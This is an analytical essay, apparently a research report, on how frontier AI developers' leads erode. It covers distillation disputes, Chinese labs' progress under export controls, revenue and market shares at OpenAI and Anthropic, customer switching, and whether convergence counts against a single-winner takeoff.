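Moonshot trains its models on rented computers, mostly overseas. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the company had also bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and had used more such chips in Thailand. He accused it of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, using a platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* adds that Ryan Greenblatt found K3 identifying itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

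Moonshot attributed K3's gains to architectural changes. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who saw no good evidence of IP theft. K3's answers about its identity suggest that its training data included text written by Claude, but don't show how much or how it got there. Some could have come from ordinary web pages. Fable 5 had been public for only five weeks when K3 appeared, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's outputs could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

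### What spreads without copying outputs

Leaders and followers can both use the methods the other publishes. DeepSeek has published several methods for making models cheaper to run and train, and a firm with ten times as many chips can apply them at ten times the scale. Epoch AI therefore asks whether a given route to catching up helps followers more than leaders. If both save the same proportion of their computing power, the gap stays the same.

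Knowing that something is possible helps followers more, because the leader has already made the failed attempts. An Epoch AI article compares this to the four-minute mile. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, and the article's author had heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks. A better-documented case comes from biology, where academics who knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, built a rival within seven months. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, using perhaps half the computing power.

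Staff who change jobs take more detailed knowledge with them. Anthropic benefited from this when it was founded, but pay now tends to draw researchers to the richest firms. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays junior researchers $100,000 to $200,000.

Rivals also buy from the same suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to most of them, and Anthropic has agreed to use computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. Data companies can sell similar training material to several developers. Interconnected, a blog on technology in America and China, expects Chinese suppliers to meet the same demand for data in China, because the business is easy to enter.

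Finally, reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute as methods improve. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, several of which are speculative, and its ECI scores up to December 2025.

| Model | Released | Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.3 | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.2 | 139.3 |
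| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 17 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.6 | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 24 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 0.2 | 145.1 |

R1 scored almost 14 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute. Less than ten months later, Kimi K2 Thinking scored nearly six points higher than R1 with about the same training compute. The leaders had also improved by then.

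### Distillation and the disputes over it

Distillation transfers capability more directly. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work or create practice tasks for it. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The disputes are about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

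Training on worked reasoning from commercial models can improve a small model much more on some problems than on others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small open-weight model was trained on school mathematics problems. The model scored about 3% when trained on only questions and final answers, and between 52% and 55% when trained on worked reasoning from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On harder competition problems, the worked reasoning raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Part of the larger gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer, since the model scored below 1% before any of this training.

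The size of the student model also matters. R1 scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%. From several such comparisons, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs by several times across a broad range of tasks, but it doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold.

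In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations.

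In September Anthropic made larger claims, linking almost 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (Zhipu). It also said that Moonshot had secretly passed nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's users to Claude and later trained Kimi on the answers, as The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reported. China's commerce ministry had already said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis. A memo from Fudan University argues that America wants to keep both access to frontier AI and the competition around it aligned with its own interests.

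Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account records, and the company has a stake in the allegations because it uses them to support chip export controls. But even if the numbers are right, they don't show that distillation explains most of the followers' progress. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. It estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together got 150 to 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text). That is enough to make a real difference to a model's later training, since the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for a comparable stage. Interconnects still doesn't consider distillation crucial, and *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese developers would keep progressing without it.

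A follower that distils can overtake its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of this to distillation from Opus. Fast iteration and good data made up for the difference in size.

### The "no moat" memo

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued early and forcefully that leaders can't keep their gains. He circulated a memo inside the company in April 2023, and it leaked the next month under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat, in Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a business. Fortune (2023) reported that Sernau thought Google was losing its edge more to open-source developers building on Meta's LLaMA model than to OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo with a note that they disagreed with it.

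Sernau was right that leading models would soon have close rivals that anyone could download. By July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). (Epoch AI cautions that most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter.)

But no open-weight model has led the ECI, and the strongest have come from companies with large training budgets. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than the small models that impressed Sernau, which a hobbyist could run. Google also recovered and led the index twice in 2025.

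### Money without the lead

Meta shows that a firm with large advantages can still fall behind. In August 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B was one ECI point behind the top model. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, R1's method was public and Meta had far more computing power than DeepSeek, yet Meta's best model of that year fell far short of o1. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version of Llama 4, Behemoth, and hired researchers from rivals at great expense.

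In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a new line of models called Muse and matched both o1 and GPT-5. Published methods evidently don't help a company that fails to use them well, but one good generation of models can make up for more than a year of delay.

xAI had a different problem. Grok 3 used about ten times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored three points lower. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much as GPT-5, on Epoch AI's speculative figures, and also scored lower. xAI has never led the index. Still, its spending brought a company founded in 2023 to within three points of the leader by August 2025.

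### Whether followers need a minimum of computing power

The low figures for R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking cover only the final training run, so they understate what it takes to keep up. MiniMax and Z.AI both use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs. The models are also getting bigger. Z.AI has designed its next flagship with about 3 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as R1.

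Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI thinks that distillation and copied methods together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage at the frontier, though it doesn't rule this out. The ranking of firms gives some support to the idea that a firm needs a minimum amount of computing to stay at the frontier. The French company Mistral and China's 01.AI were third and fourth at the end of 2023, but neither was in the top eight in August 2026. Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, was already 12 points behind OpenAI's o3.

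Above that minimum, computing power is a poor predictor of a company's rank. In August 2026, Moonshot was slightly ahead of Google, and xAI and Meta were further back. So convergence is limited to a small group of perhaps eight companies, but some of them have far fewer chips than the leaders.

### What could close the routes

Secrecy about methods has had little visible effect so far. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 or o1, yet rivals caught up with o1 faster than with GPT-4. Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't stop it. In the *Distillation Game* experiment, training a student model on summaries of the reasoning helped, though less than training it on the full text, and training it on final answers alone generally worked worst. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind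 finished answers.

Contracts have done even less. Developers have long forbidden customers to use model outputs to train competing models, but Interconnects reports no known action against the smaller developers who did so. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers there get access through large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Restricting the strongest models to selected customers should work better, since rivals then can't obtain the models' answers to train on. Interconnected nevertheless predicts that such restrictions will cause only a temporary setback, mainly for independent laboratories that have come to rely on distillation. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that developers can increasingly use open-weight models as teachers instead.

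The first reports of an actual delay came in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, says that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but missed the date, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026) says the safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. One leader's safeguards are therefore less useful if a rival of similar strength leaves its own model open to distillation. This evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the ECI scores can't confirm it because they stop in August.

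American export controls on chips had been in force for more than two years when DeepSeek released R1, and they didn't prevent K3 either. The average Chinese lag has stayed at about seven months. Chinese companies might have been closer, or ahead, without the controls, so this doesn't prove the controls were useless.

An American rule that took effect on November 19 requires data centres outside China to get a licence before renting Chinese companies advanced computing power equivalent to roughly 750 or more Nvidia H100 chips. Some operators that already provide such services have until February 17, 2027, to get one. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. At the recent pace, the frontier would advance about seven ECI points in those six extra months, which is more than the entire gap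 between K3 and the frontier in August.

This is a worst-case forecast. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that measures against distillation will be felt sooner than limits on computing power, because they affect the later training behind intermediate releases, while computing limits affect the large early training runs for flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain such runs.

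Even if the rule works as intended, it will hold back only companies in China and other restricted countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI can still buy the best chips and hire one another's researchers.

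## Market shares, prices and switching

A firm with the best model still has to turn its lead into sales. Economists say a market "tips" when a seller's size gives it an advantage that attracts more customers, until little of the market is left for rivals.

### What makes a market tip

High development costs favour large sellers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI firms each spend $10 billion a year on developing models and half of their revenue on serving customers. A firm with sales of $60 billion earns $20 billion in profit, while one with sales of $20 billion breaks even. If both cut their prices by a quarter, and their sales volumes and costs stayed the same, the larger firm would still earn $5 billion but the smaller one would lose $5 billion. In the extreme case, called a natural monopoly, one seller can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. The economists Jai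 Vipra and Anton Korinek raised this possibility for the most capable AI models in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023).

This advantage is weaker in AI than in most software. Every answer takes computing power, so each new customer adds to costs, and a seller that is short of chips can't serve everyone who wants to buy. Developers also have to pay for a new model every few months, which gives rivals repeated chances to overtake.

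Network effects can also lead one company to dominate a market, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more people own one. A model's answers don't improve just because other people use it, but the developer can train on their requests, make a better product and so attract more users. In a simulation in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), this "data flywheel", if strong enough, turns a market with several competitors into a monopoly. The effect doesn't seem to have been that strong in practice. OpenAI has had far more consumers than Anthropic throughout, yet Anthropic overtook it on the ECI in June 2026.

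Finally, customers may stay with a seller because leaving is expensive or inconvenient. These switching costs are low for programmers who rent models through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through the same connection, so a programmer can switch suppliers by changing little more than the model's name in the code. Switching is harder for a company that has built and tested its procedures around one model.

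Several sellers can survive if their products differ in ways that matter to customers. The difference is vertical if everyone agrees which model is better, and horizontal if some people prefer one and some the other at the same price. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, points out that no developer can expect to always have the most capable model. With enough horizontal differentiation, a developer can keep many of its customers while a competitor has a more capable model. Sellers can also share customers who use several models at once, which economists call multihoming.

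### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies usually announce annualised revenue, which projects a recent month or quarter over a full year. The figures in the table are annualised except Anthropic's 2024 figure, which is its revenue for the whole year.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $5.5 billion (press report) | About $0.4 billion (from growth in draft prospectus) |
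| Summer 2025 | $10 billion in June (company) | More than $5 billion in August (company) |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion (press report) | About $9 billion (press report) |
| February to March 2026 | About $24 billion (company) | $14 billion (company) |
| May 2026 | No figure | More than $47 billion (company) |
| July to August 2026 | More than $40 billion (unnamed sources) | $65 billion (press report) |
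| September 2026 | About $50 billion (press report) | About $68 billion (third-quarter revenue in company filing, times four) |

*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) lists most of the companies' own announcements. The figures for the end of 2025 come from The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*. OpenAI's finance chief has also said that the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025.

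The most reliable figures come from the documents Anthropic filed before its initial public offering in November 2026. Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026).

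OpenAI's recent revenue figures are much less reliable. In late September, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) reported an estimate from unnamed sources. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* later put the figure at about $50 billion. Investors had heard that revenue was up 70% and reached the higher estimate by applying that increase to a starting figure of $40 billion. They used methods meant for Anthropic, which calculates annualised revenue differently.

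Sales through cloud companies are another problem. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps part of it, Anthropic could count the full $100 or only its own share. Peterson notes reports that AI companies differ on this. The choice matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). But even if Anthropic counts the full price, the cloud companies would have to keep more than half of what these customers pay to bring Anthropic's $68 billion down to OpenAI's $50 billion.

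Anthropic's revenue went from less than a tenth of OpenAI's in 2024 to probably more than OpenAI's in 2026. This fits poorly with the claim that an early leader takes the market, because OpenAI had the best model for almost a year and a much larger business, and still probably lost first place.

The evidence so far shows two large sellers whose order has changed once. Anthropic could still be the eventual winner, but third-quarter growth rates give no sign that it was pulling away. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by 47% in the third, when OpenAI's reportedly rose 70%. The two third-quarter rates aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's is the change from the previous quarter and OpenAI's is the rise within the quarter.

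Anthropic's sales also count against the idea that the best model brings in the customers, because the company won a great deal of business without leading in general capability. It didn't lead the ECI at any time between September 2024 and June 2026, yet its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits its commercial position largely to an early focus on business customers. Claude may also have been better at programming than a general index can show.

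### How readily developers and companies switch

Fradkin followed OpenRouter's daily usage from January to April 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers took up each new model within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 mainly replaced Claude 3.5, with no obvious fall in the use of other companies' models. Use of the two Gemini models grew without clearly displacing any other model.

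Claude 3.7 was the most popular model in two large coding apps, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less ($1.25 per million tokens, compared with $3) and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, a better fit with the coding tools, or qualities the benchmark didn't measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also been out for only a few weeks, at first in a free version with tight usage limits.

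Turnover was much higher over a longer period. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models at the end of the study had only 20% of the traffic four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier.

Demirer and colleagues also had data on companies that rent models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and these customers looked more settled. The share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of them still gave over 90% of their work to a single model, which the study interprets as a sign that they were only trying out the others. Azure's main closed models at the time came from OpenAI and xAI, so some of these companies may simply have been moving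 between two versions of GPT. (Three of the study's four authors worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.)

Buyers also respond less to price than one might expect. Several hosts often sell the same open-weight model, and if customers cared only about price, the cheapest host would get nearly all the business. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts its price by 1%, its sales rise by only slightly more than 1% in the short run. Speed and reliability differ between hosts, and some customers probably don't check prices every day.

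OpenRouter's data probably exaggerate how freely customers across the whole market switch models. The company handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its customers are disproportionately young firms building apps, and developers who sign up for a marketplace of hundreds of models are presumably more willing than most to switch between them.

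Surveys of larger companies show a big change in market shares with little outright switching. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives these shares of what companies spend on language models:

| Seller | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All others | 31% | 12% |

The market shares match those published by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so gains if the company looks successful. Anthropic's filings support the direction of the change, though not the exact market shares.

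Only 11% of the teams surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from a supplier they already used. Because so few switched, much of Anthropic's 16-percentage-point gain in share in 2025 probably came from new spending rather than from customers who left a rival. In a fast-growing market, a seller can lose half its share while its sales rise. Gaining share through new spending may become harder once most companies have chosen their suppliers.

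*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the market for running models became less concentrated over three years. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal sellers score 2,000. The market's HHI fell from 4,558 to 2,086, equivalent to going from slightly more than two equal sellers to slightly fewer than five.

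The survey of companies gives a different result. In that part of the market, the order of the leading firms changed, but concentration fell little, if at all. The top three sellers' combined share of spending rose from 69% in 2023 to 88% in 2025, and the sum of their squared shares went from about 2,700 to about 2,800. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that such conclusions depend on how the market is defined. It also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that high concentration doesn't prove competition has weakened, because it can come from efficient firms winning customers.

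### Why consumers have stayed with ChatGPT

ChatGPT has kept its consumer business through every change of leading model. OpenAI had more than 500 million weekly users in June 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*. By August 2026 the company claimed more than a billion across its products, as Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* reported. Anthropic has been less successful with consumers than with businesses. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

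Consumers have less reason to switch than developers. Many use a free version, so a rival can't win them over by charging less, and they may not notice that another model is better at everyday requests. Developers pay by the token and can run the same test on several models.

This part of the market has come closest to tipping, although Google is a stronger challenger than Anthropic because it can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine and phones. OpenAI kept adding users even while Google or Anthropic was ahead on the ECI. Its position therefore shows that one seller can dominate part of the market through habit and an early start, but is little evidence of what a better model would win.

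### Falling prices and the value of a short lead

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen very fast. Demirer and colleagues estimate that matching the best models of 2023 cost about a thousandth as much by late 2025, which means the price halved roughly every three months if it fell steadily. Du, using different data for 2020 to 2026, finds a decline of about 600-fold and a shift towards price cuts driven by competition starting in May 2024.

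Sellers of the best models have mostly not cut their prices. A closed model usually keeps its launch price for as long as it is on sale, and its successor often launches at a similar price. Customers moved to the newer models, so the average price they paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025. A seller must keep releasing better models to maintain its revenue, because much cheaper equivalents of each model soon appear.

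Customers pay extra for closed models. Open-weight models cost about 90% less at the same measured capability, but they handled less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, likewise finds that price alone explains little about which models people use. It suggests that price will matter more to buyers as models become more alike. Many buyers also don't need the best model. Programmers tend to use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly choose much weaker ones.

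A short lead is worth surprisingly little if all it brings is a higher price. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm sells $40 billion worth of AI a year at ordinary prices, and that having the best model lets it charge 20% more without losing customers. If the lead lasts seven weeks, about the typical time one model has spent at the top of the ECI, the firm earns an extra

$40 billion × 7/52 × 20% ≈ $1.1 billion.

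The premium would pay for less than six days of Anthropic's actual purchase and lease commitments, which total $69.8 billion over the next 12 months.

If the firm ordinarily keeps 10% of its sales as profit, the $1.1 billion premium triples its profit for those seven weeks. A leader can therefore be far more profitable than an only slightly worse rival, which helps explain why firms spend so much to be first.

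Customers who arrive during the lead and then stay could be worth more than the premium. If they add 10% to the firm's sales for two years, they bring in $8 billion, or about $4 billion after the cost of serving them if that cost is half of the revenue. The value of being first depends heavily on whether new customers stay, and the studies of switching suggest that many companies stay.

Anthropic's accounts don't yet show that a lead brings lasting profit. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Tech Portal. Sales rose 47% between the two quarters, and Claude Fable 5 led the ECI for at least the first half of the third quarter. The loss may partly reflect spending on future growth, so it doesn't rule out lasting profit.

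### Whether revenue can buy the next lead

Even a small profit from each lead could matter if it paid for the computing power to train a better next model. Much of the evidence on copying and convergence doesn't rule out this revenue loop, described earlier, because a company that copies a method still needs the computers to use it.

Anthropic's spending illustrates the first half of this loop. The company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). By November 2026 it had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Few companies could sign such contracts, so the cost of computing power may well keep newcomers out.

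It has done less to separate the firms already at the frontier. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was only about $4.6 billion, so investors paid for much of its computing power that year. A firm with lower AI sales can still get computing power as long as investors will back it. In June 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion to expand its AI infrastructure. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) adds that Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and that SpaceX had arranged a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers.

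The ownership of the large clusters also weakens the loop. AI developers without their own clouds rent computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the main clouds. Anthropic has named Amazon its main training partner and has agreed to use capacity from SpaceX, although both develop competing models. Part of what Anthropic earns therefore goes to its rivals, which can spend it on their own research. Amazon and Google also each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Concentrated computing power could make these companies very powerful without putting one AI developer permanently ahead.

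The contracts carry risks for the leader as well. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic must pay about 80% of at least $518 billion in infrastructure commitments whether or not it uses the computers. It would still owe most of that money if it fell behind for a year. Its revenue is less certain. Five customers brought in about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, and the draft prospectus warned that many of its largest clients could cut their spending because they had no long-term contracts.

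Investors are nevertheless paying prices that only lasting success would justify. In spring 2026, they valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Peterson calculated how much revenue would justify those valuations. He assumed that sales grow at a steady rate for ten years, that the share of revenue left as cash rises from −10% to 25%, and that investors want a return of 15% a year. OpenAI would then need annual revenue of $1.32 trillion after ten years, and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. If investors wanted only 10% a year and the share left as cash reached 40%, the companies would need $347 billion and $386 billion.

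In the first calculation, about three-quarters of each company's value comes from money it would earn after the tenth year. A series of seven-week leads wouldn't produce those earnings unless customers stayed with the company between leads. The two valuations could reflect an expectation of two winners or of only one, since an investor who gave each company an even chance of taking the whole market would also value them about equally.

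### OpenAI and Cursor

A seller can also withhold its models from a competitor. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, agreed to buy the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, for $60 billion in shares. Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several companies. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together.

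On August 28, soon after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. It also decided not to provide any new models before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI didn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It says that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

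OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since Cursor competes with its coding agent, Codex. The research firm IDC argues in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turns access to models into a way to compete. This is an example of a developer keeping its newest model out of a rival's product, as a leader would have to do to keep its gain.

The harm to Cursor is limited because other companies sell models of similar quality. Programmers who prefer OpenAI's models can also buy access from OpenAI directly and connect it to Cursor themselves. If OpenAI were the only company with a frontier model, the same refusal might ruin Cursor. OpenAI also gives up Cursor's business, some of which will probably go to Anthropic or Google. AI developers that rent computers from Amazon or SpaceX are exposed to the same tactic, because they depend on a competitor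 to renew the contract.

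## Whether convergence counts against the argument

In August 2025, David Sacks treated the similarity between the leading models as evidence against a fast takeoff. His post, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in full, contains a valid argument:

1. If the leading model were rapidly improving itself and its owner kept the gains, it would leave its rivals far behind.
2. The leading models are close together, and companies keep overtaking one another.
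3. Therefore, either the leading model isn't rapidly improving itself or its owner isn't keeping the gains.

Sacks went further than this. He chose the first explanation, although the same clustering would appear if rivals shared in the gains. He also concluded that the "Doomer narratives" were wrong, which follows only if they required the loop to be strong by 2025. He didn't state that premise, and he weakened it by remarking that people still had to set the models' goals and check their output. Models that needed this supervision could not have been doing most of the work of building their successors. The best-known takeoff scenario of the year, *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters, put the takeoff no earlier than 2027.

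Tyler Cowen endorsed the post and pointed to GPT-5, which is evidence about how much one company improved. But GPT-5 was a poor measure of what OpenAI could build. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company could have made another giant model. OpenAI was short of chips, so it chose a model that would be cheaper to run.

Sacks also quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected convergence to lead to a balance of power among many combinations of people and AI. Srinivasan's view is a forecast, and Sacks himself was more cautious about the future. A market can have several strong competitors for years and still end up with one dominant company. Axios gave the example of Google, which came to dominate web search when that industry already seemed well established.

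### Replies to the inference

One reply is that the test came too early. In September 2025, Mowshowitz answered people who said GPT-5 had disproved the idea that human-level AI was close. He compared them to someone who hears in November 2019 that Covid is probably coming and calls it a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody they know has caught it. He was defending a forecast about timing, but the comparison also works for convergence. If a leader pulls away only after AI does much of the research, one would expect similar models in 2023 to 2025, because people were still doing most of the research. Even in a mathematical model with fixed rules, the gap can shrink first and widen later, as the earlier example of two firms showed.

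Several firms could also take off together, in which case the takeoff would still be fast but there would be no single winner. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* observed in February 2026 that America's major laboratories had all begun to automate large parts of their research. In October, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to the blog therandomarchivist's *2027*. Two weeks later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases.

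A third reply is that the public sees only part of the lead. Mowshowitz asked why a laboratory with an exceptional research model and easy access to capital would let its competitors use that model. Anthropic had gained revenue and recruits from its coding agent, Claude Code, but rivals could use the agent too. *AI 2027* forecasts that companies will release few new models during an intelligence explosion, as Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains. If this is right, public rankings could change little for most of a takeoff.

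### The sceptics' rejoinder

A sceptic can answer that these replies make the argument very hard to refute. Whenever the models are close, its defenders can say that it is too early, that everyone is taking off, or that the real leader is hidden. The Covid comparison is reasonable because people who knew how the disease spread could say roughly when cases should appear. Not knowing anyone with Covid meant little in February 2020, but would have meant a lot a year later. Someone who predicts a single winner should likewise say when rivals should start to fall behind, for example once AI does a certain share of the research.

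Spillovers may also speed up as the leader does, because a rival that rents the leader's newest model can use it to build a better one. Whitfill raised this objection to a claim he attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that recursive self-improvement could secure America's lead over China.

OpenAI has since started selling a model that could help rivals in this way. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also strengthened its protections against distillation, which makes it harder to train a rival model on Astra's answers, but customers can still benefit from code that Astra writes.

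Sceptics can cite both slow progress and convergence, but slow progress makes convergence weaker evidence for their case. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop. But the weaker the loop has been, the less convergence shows about what a strong one would do to the gap between firms.

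### How much convergence should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If b is the strength of a belief before the evidence, t is the chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, and f is the chance of seeing it if the belief is false, then

new belief = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim "a takeoff with one winner will happen eventually". The probabilities in this example are invented. Convergence from 2023 to 2025 was likely whether or not the claim is true, so let its probability be 0.90 if the claim is true (t) and 0.95 if it is false (f). Those three years of data lower the person's estimate from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.665), or about 29%.

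A strong reading of the prediction in Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck is that "the best 2025/26 models will be out of reach". Close rivals in 2026 would be surprising if this were true and ordinary if it were false, so we can set t to 0.1 and f to 0.9. The same 30% then falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 5%.

Convergence therefore counts far more heavily against the dated claim than against the open-ended one, but how heavily depends on how the dated claim is read. The deck used the plural "companies", and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since GPT-4. If the claim was only that a small group would stay in front, close rivals in 2026 would be less surprising. With t at 0.4 for this reading, belief in the dated claim falls to 16% instead of 5%.

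The early data barely weaken the open-ended claim, because a runaway leader was unlikely to appear by 2025 even if the claim is true. If one had appeared, belief in the claim would have risen from 30% to 46%, assuming a 10% chance of seeing one by then if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false.

### 2026 as a first test

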